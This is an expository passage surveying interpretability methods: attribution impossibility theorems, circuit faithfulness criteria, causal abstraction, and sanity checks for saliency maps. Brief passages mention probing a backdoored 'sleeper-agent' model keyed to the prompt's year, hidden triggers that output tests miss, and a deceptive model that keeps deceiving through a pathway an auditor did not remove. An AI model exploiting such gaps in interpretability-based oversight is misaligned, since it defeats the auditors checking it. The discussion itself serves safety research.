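The single-feature models *f*(*x*) = *x* and *g*(*x*) = 3*x* − 2*x*² both output 0 at the reference *x* = 0 and 1 at *x* = 1, so any method that satisfies additive completeness must give *x* a score of 1 in both models. But at *x* = 1, *f* is rising with slope 1, while *g*, which peaks at *x* = 3/4, is falling with slope −1. If *x* is income and the output is a credit rating, a small raise would help an applicant at *x* = 1 under *f* and hurt the same applicant under *g*.

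Someone who sees only the score has to guess whether the model is *f* or *g*. Both models give the same score, so any rule based on it answers "rising" with the same probability *p* for both. The answer is right with probability *p* for *f* and 1 − *p* for *g*. These probabilities add up to 1, so the rule does no better than flipping a coin with bias *p* and ignoring the score.

Bilodeau and colleagues define "no better than random guessing" in terms of a user who tests one hypothesis about the model against another. They measure how often the user is right under each hypothesis, taking the worst case over the models that fit it. Random guessing gives two rates that sum to 1, and for the questions the theorem covers, no way of reading the scores gives a higher sum.

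With several features, additive completeness fixes only the total, so a method could still reveal slopes through how it divides that total. Linearity prevents this when the model is a sum of separate functions *fᵢ*(*xᵢ*). It gives each feature the score it would get in its own one-feature model, and additive completeness sets that score to *fᵢ*(*xᵢ*) − *fᵢ*(*x′ᵢ*). (With a distribution of reference inputs, an average replaces the last term.) The problem with *f* and *g* can therefore occur for any feature of a larger model.

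The theorem also requires a "moderately rich" class of models. Linear models don't qualify, because their slope is the same everywhere and the score determines it. The class has to include functions that behave differently near the input but compensate elsewhere, so that the score stays the same. In the one-feature example, a line with a single bend, which climbs to 1.1 at *x* = 0.9 and then drops to 1 at *x* = 1, gets the same score as *f*. ReLU networks compute functions made of straight pieces like these, so even very small networks can represent one.

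The theorem covers two tasks that people often give as reasons for using attribution. One is recourse, which Bilodeau and colleagues illustrate by asking how income affects the predicted probability of loan default. The other is finding spurious features, where the user wants to know whether the output responds to a feature at all, for example whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. A high score doesn't establish that it does, since a function that rises to 1 by *x* = 1/2 and then stays flat also gives *x* a score of 1 at *x* = 1. A score of zero doesn't establish that the output ignores the feature either, since *x*(1 − *x*) is 0 at both *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, which gives *x* a score of 0 at *x* = 1 even though the slope there is −1.

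### Does it follow that people should stop?

Some researchers wanted people to stop using such methods even before the theorem existed. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, cite Cynthia Rudin's 2019 call to do so. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, lists an early version of the theorem among the results that show the limits of explanation methods, and notes that people still consider using them in healthcare. The theorem strengthens these concerns, but it supports a general ban only if trained networks behave like the worst case and users are asking about behaviour near the input.

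A rich model class contains pairs like *f* and *g*, but training may rarely produce them. If the output only ever rises, or only ever falls, as income increases, the sign of the score does reveal the direction, once the user accounts for whether the applicant's income is above or below the reference. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) acknowledges the same limit on its own impossibility theorem, which is about finding the faulty stage in a pipeline of AI components. The proof constructs a pipeline whose components can't be told apart by their outputs, and real pipelines without that structure allow better attribution.

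So the question is partly empirical. Bilodeau and colleagues report that their impossibility result also applies to neural networks on real data. This shows that the problem isn't confined to functions constructed for a proof, though it doesn't establish how common the problem is in deployed systems.

The theorem does not cover plain gradients, which complicates the axiomatic case in the previous section. Gradients fail the sensitivity axiom, and this failure was a main reason for inventing integrated gradients. Yet gradients distinguish *f* from *g* perfectly at *x* = 1.

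Gradients can mislead about larger steps, though. At *x* = 0.7 the slope of *g* is +0.2, but moving up to *x* = 1 lowers the output from 1.12 to 1. Günther and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could still be the true one, measured by how well functions in that set can fit random noise. If all we know is that the model is differentiable, its gradient at one point is uninformative. SHAP scores are also uninformative if all we know is that the model is a decision tree.

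Gradients become informative if we also assume that slopes and curvature are small, and SHAP does if we assume that the tree is shallow. A developer could also vouch that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input. Günther and colleagues leave open whether these enriched explanations can meet legal requirements or whether people will have to abandon the methods.

The other condition, that users care about local behaviour, often fails. A user might ask why this applicant got a higher rating than the reference applicant. A score of 1 is then right for both *f* and *g*, because *x* accounts for the whole difference. Similarly, if an investigator gives the sleeper-agent model a prompt dated 2024 and the same prompt dated 2023, integrated gradients must assign the entire change in output to the year, since nothing else differs. That attribution is correct, and the investigator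 doesn't need to know how the model would respond to a year slightly different from 2024. But the investigator had to suspect the year already, and could have learned as much by comparing the model's answers to the two prompts.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend something close to that comparison. They mainly advise defining the end task concretely, and they prove that simply evaluating the model repeatedly can then beat SHAP and integrated gradients. For instance, to find out whether more income would help an applicant, the user samples many nearby inputs with different incomes, runs the model on each and checks how the output changes. More queries make the answer more reliable but take more compute, which is a minor concern for a small tabular model but a major one for a large language model.

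Querying a model still requires the choices that cause problems for attribution methods. The user must decide which inputs count as nearby and whether the other features should change along with income. Querying also tests only what somebody thinks to ask about, which is a serious limitation for safety researchers looking for a hidden trigger. The theorem gives these researchers a reason to distrust a reassuring attribution score, but no reason to prefer output tests for finding triggers.

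### What happened to clustering

Machine learning had an earlier impossibility theorem about a popular family of methods. Clustering methods sort data points into groups using only the distances between them. Kleinberg's *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002) sets out three requirements:

- scale-invariance: multiplying every distance by the same number does not change the groups;
- richness: every possible grouping is the output for some set of distances;
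- consistency: shrinking distances within groups and stretching distances between them does not change the groups.

No clustering method satisfies richness, consistency and scale-invariance together. By richness, some set of distances puts all the points in one group, and another set splits them into two. By consistency, the points stay in one group if we shrink any of the distances in the first set. We can scale the second set down until every distance is smaller than its counterpart in the first. The method must then put the points in one group to be consistent, but it must also keep them in two to be scale-invariant, because scaling all the distances by the same factor can't change the groups.

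Kleinberg uses one algorithm, single-linkage, to show that any two of the requirements can be met together. It starts with every point in its own group and repeatedly joins the closest groups, and the stopping rule determines which requirement it violates.

| When single-linkage stops | Requirement it gives up |
|---|---|
| at a fixed number of groups | richness |
| at a fixed distance | scale-invariance |
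| at a fixed fraction of the largest distance | consistency |

The popular *k*-means method, which assigns points to the nearest of *k* centres, also violates consistency. Kleinberg read the theorem as describing trade-offs, so people can distinguish methods by which properties they lack. He didn't conclude that anyone should give up *k*-means.

In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David (2008) went further and called the impossibility largely an "artifact" of the formalism. Tightening groups and moving them apart should make us more confident in a grouping, but it can also make a different grouping better still, which the consistency axiom forbids. For example, if six groups are arranged in three pairs and we move the pairs far apart, the six groups are as good as before, but three groups now describe the data better.

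Ackerman and Ben-David instead applied the axioms to measures of clustering quality. A quality measure takes the data and a proposed grouping and returns a score. Consistency now requires only that the change not worsen the original grouping's score, so the three-group alternative can still score better. The reformulated axioms are compatible, and several natural measures satisfy them. They also object that respectable clustering methods violate each of Kleinberg's axioms, which is a reason to doubt that the axioms define clustering.

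Another way to avoid the conflict between the axioms is to change the output. In *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) let a method return nested groups, so the six groups can sit inside the three. Infinitely many methods, including a form of single-linkage, then satisfy versions of all the axioms, though similar forms of several other standard methods still fail.

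People kept using clustering after the theorem. Seven years later, the organisers of *Clustering*, a 2009 NIPS workshop, called clustering one of the most widely used techniques for exploring data. In a 2012 paper, also titled *Clustering*, von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon argued that nobody can judge a clustering method without knowing what the user wants the groups for. Bilodeau and colleagues give much the same advice about attribution. Von Luxburg later co-wrote the paper on informative explanations.

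The comparison is only partly reassuring for users of SHAP. Kleinberg proved that three ideals for clustering conflict, but a biologist who wants exactly five groups can give up richness without losing anything, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues showed that attribution scores can fail at a task people use them for. Changing the formalism won't help an applicant who has already acted on wrong advice from those scores.

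### What an impossibility theorem can change

A theorem can help people decide which of their demands to drop. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study rankings of features by their overall importance to a model. When two features are strongly correlated, equally good models may rely on either one, depending on the random training seed. A ranking that accurately describes each model must then change between training runs, so a stable ranking must misdescribe some of the models unless it ranks the features as tied. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between interchangeable features. An analyst who wants to know which features matter for the prediction problem loses little by this, but an auditor explaining one particular model still needs that model's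 own scores.

Theorems can also change how researchers present new methods. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which scores a language model's internal components, includes a proof that its method is neither complete nor linear in the sense of Bilodeau and colleagues. The scores matter only relative to one another, so adding 10 to all of them changes nothing, and their sum can't be required to match the change in output. In 2017 a failure of additive completeness counted against a method, but here it means that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply. This is a modest advantage, because random scores are also neither complete nor linear, and evidence that the method works is still needed.

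Loose summaries make the theorem seem stronger than it is. Caraker and colleagues write that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist", although SHAP has both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper about false discoveries, cites the theorem as showing that no attribution method satisfies intuitive criteria across broad model classes. Readers of either sentence could reasonably conclude that all attribution is hopeless, and would not learn that the theorem does not apply to plain gradients or that its result depends on the question being asked.

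Users seem not to have drawn that conclusion. More than two years after the theorem appeared in a leading journal, Caraker and colleagues still described SHAP importance rankings as the most widely used way of explaining machine learning predictions. A more realistic aim is to change what people report alongside the scores. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist so that studies using additive attributions state the assumptions behind their scores. The theorem also suggests that a bank using SHAP to advise rejected applicants should change the recommended feature's value, run the model again and check that the decision improves.

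## Formal criteria for circuits and causal explanations

A circuit is a claim about a model's internal parts, so researchers can test it by changing those parts and watching the output. This is part of the appeal of mechanistic interpretability, which many researchers took up in place of attribution. For years, though, researchers largely set their own standard in each paper for when a circuit or proposed algorithm was good enough to believe. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods, criticizes most studies for using ad hoc evaluations and sharing no theoretical foundations. Several groups have proposed formal criteria, which do for circuits roughly what the axioms did for attribution.

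### Faithfulness, circuit completeness and minimality

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small performs a task called indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence that introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", and it should continue with "Mary". In their account, some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit they identified has 26 of the model's 144 heads.

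To run the circuit by itself, they fixed the output of every other head at its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. They then measured *F*, the average amount by which the model's score for the right name exceeds its score for the wrong one. The full model *M* has *F*(*M*) = 3.56. They asked three things of a circuit *C*:

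- faithfulness: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small, so the circuit does the task about as well as the model;
- circuit completeness: |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| is small for every set *K* of heads in the circuit, so the same damage hurts the circuit and the model equally;
- minimality: for every head in the circuit, there is some set *K* such that removing the head as well as *K* changes *F* a lot.

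Faithfulness here compares only the circuit's performance with the model's, not what each computes. Suppose a model contains two identical subcircuits and succeeds if either one works. The first subcircuit alone is perfectly faithful. But if *K* is that whole subcircuit, removing it leaves nothing of the proposed circuit, while the model still succeeds using the second. The proposed circuit is therefore incomplete. The two subcircuits together are complete, and they are also minimal because every part of one matters once the other is removed.

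GPT-2 small has redundancy of this kind. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the name, *F* fell by only 5%, because backup heads copied it instead.

The circuit found by Wang and colleagues scored within 0.46 of the full model, achieving 87% of its performance. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1%. Completeness was harder to test because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Tests on random subsets and whole groups of heads found no serious problem, but a search for the most damaging subsets found a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire score. Wang and colleagues reported this as a failure. They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads. It was just as faithful but did worse on the easier completeness tests, and both circuits scored similarly badly on the hardest one.

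Later work has made the criteria stricter. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns similar requirements into statistical tests and applies them to six published circuits. For two of them, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model. Faithfulness also depends on the prompts. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found in GPT-2 using prompts with two people scored 0.07 for faithfulness on those prompts and −0.62 on prompts with three people.

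### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests an explanation by replacing activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right, then checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Suppose a model correctly answers 2 × (3 + 5) = 16, and the hypothesis is that a component *h* carries only the sum in the brackets. The brackets in 4 × (1 + 7) also sum to 8, so if a researcher copies the activation of *h* from that calculation into the first, the model should still answer 16.

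The full procedure makes such replacements at random throughout the model. If a part carries a certain value under the hypothesis, its replacement comes from an input with the same value, while a part that is irrelevant under the hypothesis can be replaced using any input. The researcher then measures how much of the model's performance remains. Redwood Research used the method on a small language model's induction behaviour and on a model that checks whether parentheses balance.

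Vague hypotheses pass such tests more easily. Someone who claims only that the whole model computes the answer permits almost no replacements, so the model's behaviour barely changes and the researcher learns nothing. Researchers therefore have to consider how detailed a hypothesis is when they interpret a good score.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing checks that the output stays the same when it should, while an interchange intervention checks that it changes as predicted. The researcher again runs the model on 2 × (3 + 5), but this time copies in the activation of *h* from a run on 3 × (2 + 1), where the brackets sum to 3. If *h* carries the inner sum, the model should now compute 2 × 3 and output 6, whereas other hypotheses about *h* predict other answers.

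| What *h* carries | Predicted output after the swap |
|---|---|
| the inner sum | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| the number outside the brackets | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| the final answer | 9 |
| nothing the model uses | 16 |

An output of 6 is evidence for the first hypothesis, but one swap could succeed by luck, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the output that the proposed algorithm predicts. If both inputs in every pair are the same, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy.

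Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, provide the theory behind this test. They treat the network *N* and the algorithm *A* as two causal models, with a translation τ from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables and a translation ω from interventions on one to interventions on the other. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

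τ(Solve(*N* after *i*)) = Solve(*A* after ω(*i*)),

where Solve gives the values that all the variables end up with. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. IIA is a graded version of this condition that compares only outputs.

Geiger and colleagues' worked example is a network that takes two pairs of shapes and outputs whether both pairs match or both don't. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for each pair. With three shapes there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 ways to swap one of the variables and 81³ = 531,441 ways to swap both from separate inputs. They set the weights by hand to implement the algorithm, and their code confirms that the condition holds. Researchers who study a language model can only sample the possible swaps.

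In a trained network, a variable rarely has its own separate set of neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), developed by members of the same group, therefore learns a rotation of the activation space. The researcher rotates the activations, swaps a few coordinates and rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. DAS can find variables spread over many neurons, but it optimises the same kind of score that researchers later treat as evidence.

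### Axioms for each step of an interpretation

A network can give the predicted outputs without going through the predicted steps. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, address this with four axioms adapted from program analysis. An interpretation must come with two kinds of translator. One, α, reads a human-understandable value from the activations, and the other, γ, writes such a value back as activations. The axioms then cover two comparisons, each made in two ways:

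| | One step on its own | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| The values inside agree | component equivalence | prefix equivalence |
| The model's output survives replacement | component replaceability | prefix replaceability |

Suppose the interpretation's first step for 2 × (3 + 5) is to add the numbers in the brackets. Equivalence requires α to read 8 from the network after the corresponding layers. Replaceability requires the network to return 16 when γ supplies the 8 in place of those layers' output. Each axiom must hold with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs drawn from a chosen distribution, so an analyst can check it by counting violations on a test set and calculating a confidence interval.

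The right-hand column matters because small errors accumulate. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 2% of inputs, the whole interpretation could be wrong on as many as 40%. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known analysis of a network trained on modular addition gave evidence similar to what the component axioms require, but none like what the prefix axioms require. They tested all four axioms on that network and on a new one that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. They found that the second network reads in the clauses and then tries different assignments of true and false.

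These axioms come with no uniqueness theorem. They apply to one interpretation at a time, and several could satisfy them. Palumbo and colleagues believe the axioms are necessary but say they may not always be sufficient.

### Two laws for interventions

All these tests depend on interventions, but a change that is too drastic, such as replacing the whole network with a different one, reveals nothing about the original network. Geiger and colleagues therefore single out families of interventions, called intervention algebras, that obey two laws. In these laws, *x* ∘ *y* means doing *x* and then *y*.

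- Commutativity: if *x* and *y* target different variables, *x* ∘ *y* = *y* ∘ *x*.
- Left-annihilativity: if they target the same variable, *x* ∘ *y* = *y*.

Setting the bracketed sum to 3 and the outside number to 4 gives 12, whichever is set first. Setting the sum to 3 and then to 7 has the same effect as setting it only to 7. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes such interventions as modular because a researcher can perform one without disturbing the results of another.

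Geiger and colleagues prove that any family of interventions built from these two laws has the same structure as setting variables to fixed values, though these need not be the network's original variables. For example, setting the tens digit to 9 turns 347 into 397. Such interventions obey both laws, so a digit can count as a variable even if the model stores the number as a whole. Flipping a bit breaks the second law because flipping it twice restores the original value. Steering breaks it too, because adding a vector twice moves the activations twice as far. Steering can still be useful, but it does not set a variable to a value in this sense.

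The laws classify interventions but don't specify which method to use. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) restates them but uses an older, weaker requirement, apparently without any drawback. Satisfying the laws also doesn't show that a variable matters to the model's computation, because swaps after any rotation satisfy them, even a random rotation in an untrained network.

### A flexible enough map can find any algorithm

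DAS uses rotations, which are linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map between activations and variables can be arbitrarily complicated, essentially any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The result covers the kind of swaps researchers perform in practice.

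The theorem has five assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, the network must solve the task, and it must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Every layer must keep different inputs distinct, and for every possible output, each layer must have activations that produce it. The proof relies mainly on the last two assumptions. Because the activations identify the input, the map can in effect be a lookup table that contains the algorithm itself. It can look up what the algorithm would output after any swap, then send the swapped variables to an activation vector that produces that output. The last assumption guarantees that such a vector exists.

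Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps and obtained an IIA above 80% on a version of the paired-equality task in a small network with random weights. In a trained network, the intermediate variables had seemed hard to find in the third layer with rotations, but with a non-linear map IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The earlier conclusion about where the variables were located had therefore depended on the choice of map.

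The next experiments used the Mary-and-John task and the Pythia family of language models. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. Yet the non-linear map reached 100% IIA on models of every size with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most complex map aligned it with the algorithm almost perfectly from the start. The IIA of a linear map followed the model's performance much more closely.

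A high IIA can still be informative despite these results. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but training may not find it. For one algorithm, which copies the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with every map Sutter and colleagues tried, probably because the maps were too small. IIA was also low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. Requiring success on new names is a useful defence because a map that has memorised its answers will fail.

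Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the model represents the relevant features linearly. Otherwise a researcher has to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do this. The same problem arose in earlier work on probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn the task by itself. The restriction to linear maps works like an additional axiom, which anyone who cites a high IIA as evidence also has to defend.

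### Many circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether the usual criteria single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could try every possible circuit.

Different algorithms can compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then combines the results. Another checks for "first but not second" and "second but not first". If both inputs are 1, the two intermediate values are 1 and 1 in the first algorithm but 0 and 0 in the second, so the algorithms are incompatible descriptions of what happens inside the network.

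Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in a network that could each compute XOR perfectly on its own. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways, which gives more than 45,000 explanations. They then worked in the other direction, starting with only two candidate algorithms and searching for them in the network. Both fitted with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), in 159 ways in total.

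The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

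Méloux and colleagues' test of a circuit is close to faithfulness, so it is weaker than the full set of criteria from Wang and colleagues. Requiring completeness would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits, because removing one successful circuit often leaves another intact in the network, but it would be surprising if only one remained. Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the sparsest circuit, but this did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

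It is unclear how far this carries over to language models, which are much larger but also have to use their capacity for far more tasks. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why. They also question whether the problem always matters. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. An engineer who wants to predict or control a model's behaviour may accept any of several explanations, but someone who wants to know which process the model used to reach its answer cannot.

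### Makelov, Wu and the dormant pathway

The same difference in aims also explains a dispute over whether DAS finds variables that models use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can change the output in the expected way by activating a "dormant parallel pathway" that plays no part in how the model normally handles the feature.

A hypothetical layer with two numbers (*c*, *d*) can show how this happens. *c* is 1 when some feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but nothing later in the model uses *c*. *d* is 0 on every real input, but raising it would change the output just as the feature does. The model handles the feature elsewhere. Swapping either number alone between runs has no effect, because nothing uses *c* and *d* is 0 in both runs.

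But suppose the researcher swaps along the diagonal direction *u* = (1, 1)/√2. The run without the feature has activations (−1, 0) and the run with it has (1, 0). They differ by √2 along *u*, so the swap gives

(−1, 0) + √2 × *u* = (0, 1).

Now *d* is 1 and the output changes as if the feature were present. DAS could select this direction because it searches for swaps with the right effect on the output. A researcher would then report that the layer represents the feature and that the model uses it there, but the second claim would be false.

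This could be a serious mistake for a safety auditor. If a direction like *u* appeared to control deception, the auditor might monitor or remove it while the model continued to deceive through its original pathway. Makelov and colleagues ask for additional evidence that a direction is faithful to the model's own computation, but they do not conclude that researchers should stop patching directions.

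Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, credit the original paper with advancing the field but object that its definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition, so a test based on it would reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves consider sound. The objection is strong when a model spreads a variable across several directions, because a part that seems inactive in isolation may still belong in a good explanation of the whole. Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions observed in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their maps.

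Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is resolved once each side states its aim, since an explanation from DAS can predict and control the model even if it misdescribes the normal mechanism. They are right about steering, which may work well through a dormant pathway. But their answer does not help an auditor, who needs to know which pathway the model uses when nobody is intervening.

### Integrated gradients returns

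While researchers debated how to judge circuits, they also needed faster ways to find them. Activation patching takes a separate run for each connection, and even GPT-2 small has tens of thousands. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once using gradients. For a connection from component *u* to component *v*, the version called edge attribution patching (EAP) calculates

(*z*′*ᵤ* − *zᵤ*) · ∇*ᵥL*,

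where *zᵤ* is the activation of *u* on the normal input, *z*′*ᵤ* is its activation on an altered input, and the gradient shows how sensitive the measured loss *L* is to what *v* receives. The connections with the largest effects form the circuit.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) identifies a problem with this shortcut. Researchers often want *L* to measure how far the output has moved from the normal output. On the normal input that distance is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is zero and every connection scores 0. For example, let *L* = *t*², where *t* goes from 0 on the normal input to 1 on the altered one. The slope at 0 is 0, although *L* rises by 1. The average slope between the two inputs is ∫₀¹ 2*t* d*t* = 1, which equals the rise in *L*.

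The paper therefore combines EAP with integrated gradients to make EAP-IG, which averages gradients over blends of the two inputs. Zero gradients also motivated the sensitivity axiom in 2017, but this paper treats them as a practical defect to repair. It justifies the new method by measuring faithfulness. Earlier work had judged EAP by how well its circuits overlapped with ones that people had found by hand, and EAP did well by that standard. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* found that EAP's circuits were nonetheless less faithful than those from EAP-IG.

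The original axioms alone could not have justified the choice, because some of them do not hold for connections. In a chain where the input feeds one component, which feeds a second, which determines the output, each of the three connections carries the entire effect. If the output changes by 1, each connection scores 1 and the scores sum to 3 rather than 1, which violates additive completeness. This doesn't matter for finding a circuit, where the scores only have to rank the connections usefully.

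Researchers have also used integrated gradients to find sparse feature circuits, whose parts are SAE features instead of whole attention heads. Here too, they use it because it is accurate enough and takes a manageable amount of compute. There are far too many features to patch one by one, and integrated gradients estimates the effect of patching more closely where a single gradient is unreliable.

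People who need a circuit for another purpose now use the same reasoning. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses EAP-IG to decide which parts of a language model to edit when updating its knowledge. It describes activation patching as faithful but computationally intensive, warns that plain gradients can produce broken circuits that lack important components, and adopts EAP-IG to balance fidelity and efficiency. The axioms may still have helped indirectly, by making integrated gradients a familiar method to use when gradients vanish.

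## Sanity checks for saliency maps

A sanity check lets researchers reject an explanation method without agreeing on what a good explanation is. For saliency maps, the argument goes:

1. An explanation of what a model learned must depend on what it learned.
2. Method *M*'s maps barely change when researchers randomise the model's weights or its training labels.
3. So *M* does not explain what the model learned.

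Adebayo and colleagues made this argument in 2018. In their tests, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, two other methods clearly failed, and the results for the rest depended on how one compared the maps. People often misremember the paper as showing that saliency methods in general don't work.

### The tests and their results

Besides gradients and integrated gradients, the main methods tested were:

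- gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value;
- SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for many noisy copies of the image;
- Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back;
- Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps in the last convolutional layer by their average gradients and adds them up, giving a coarse heat map;
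- Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backprop map.

In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output layer back, until none remained. For Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs, this took 17 steps. They also randomised single layers while keeping the trained weights in the others. They repeated the test on small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing).

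For its label test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST training images and trained new networks to fit more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has only memorised its training set and does no better than chance on new images. A map that explains how images relate to their correct labels should therefore look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

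"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared the maps by eye and with four measures. Two are rank correlations, one using the signs of the scores and one ignoring them, which measure how similarly two maps rank the pixels. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of edges.

| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
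|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided Backprop | no change | some change, but most of the digit still scores positive |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | signs change, outline of the object remains | signs change, outline remains |

Guided Grad-CAM behaved like Guided Backprop when the weights were random. In one example, the Guided Backprop map for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays was virtually indistinguishable from the map for the same network with completely random weights, so a doctor couldn't have told from the map whether the network had learned anything.

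Integrated gradients and gradient × input had mixed results because both methods multiply by the image, which stays visible in the map even when the gradients are random. After the weights in several blocks of Inception had been randomized, the outline of a bird was still visible and the unsigned rank correlation with the original map was still high, but the signed correlation had fallen to zero almost immediately. Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure, since by SSIM its Inception maps stayed about as close to the originals as Guided Backprop's did.

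### Why random networks can draw outlines

Adebayo and colleagues used a tiny network to explain why some saliency maps look like the output of an edge detector. The network slides a 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Each pixel affects nine positions, and its gradient is the sum of the filter weights at the positions where the ReLU is active. Inside an evenly coloured region, the ReLU is active either at all nine positions or at none, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, the ReLU may be active at only some of the nine positions, which gives a different gradient. Edges can therefore stand out even if the filter is random, and someone who sees a bird's outline in the map may take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird.

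*When Explanations Lie* (2019) explains mathematically why some methods that modify backpropagation ignore the later layers. Passing scores back through a network amounts to multiplying by a chain of matrices, and under the proof's conditions, the product of these matrices converges to a rank-1 matrix as the chain gets longer. A rank-1 matrix turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the later layers can change the overall strength of the saliency map but not its pattern.

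### Signs and black pixels

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), an early workshop version of the study, found that integrated gradients stayed almost perfectly correlated with the original scores as a digit classifier's weights became random. Two of the inventors of integrated gradients replied in *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), attributing the result to the way it was measured.

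Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so with a black reference input they all score zero, regardless of the network. The workshop paper also took the scores' absolute values, so these pixels tied for the lowest rank in both maps. With 80% of the pixels tied at zero, the two maps would have a rank correlation of about 0.98 even if the remaining pixels had unrelated positive scores.

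When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. When they removed the signs but counted only the non-black pixels, it fell to about 0.4, which is what they got by multiplying the same image by two sets of random numbers.

Adebayo and colleagues said that their later conference paper addressed these concerns, and it does report the correlation both with and without signs. But they still warn in it that an analyst could believe an integrated gradients map was legitimate when it came from a network trained on random labels. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that visualisation needed more work. So the scores from integrated gradients depend on what the network learned, though people may not see this in the map.

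### When the right map would not change

A map can also stay the same because the correct explanation stays the same. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. If a random network also responds to the digit, a correct map would highlight it both before and after training. They call this confounding, because the task determines both what the model learns and which images researchers test it on.

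They therefore designed tasks where a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a randomized network would. In one task, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some MNIST images, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape. Both reached 99% accuracy. Guided Backprop highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.

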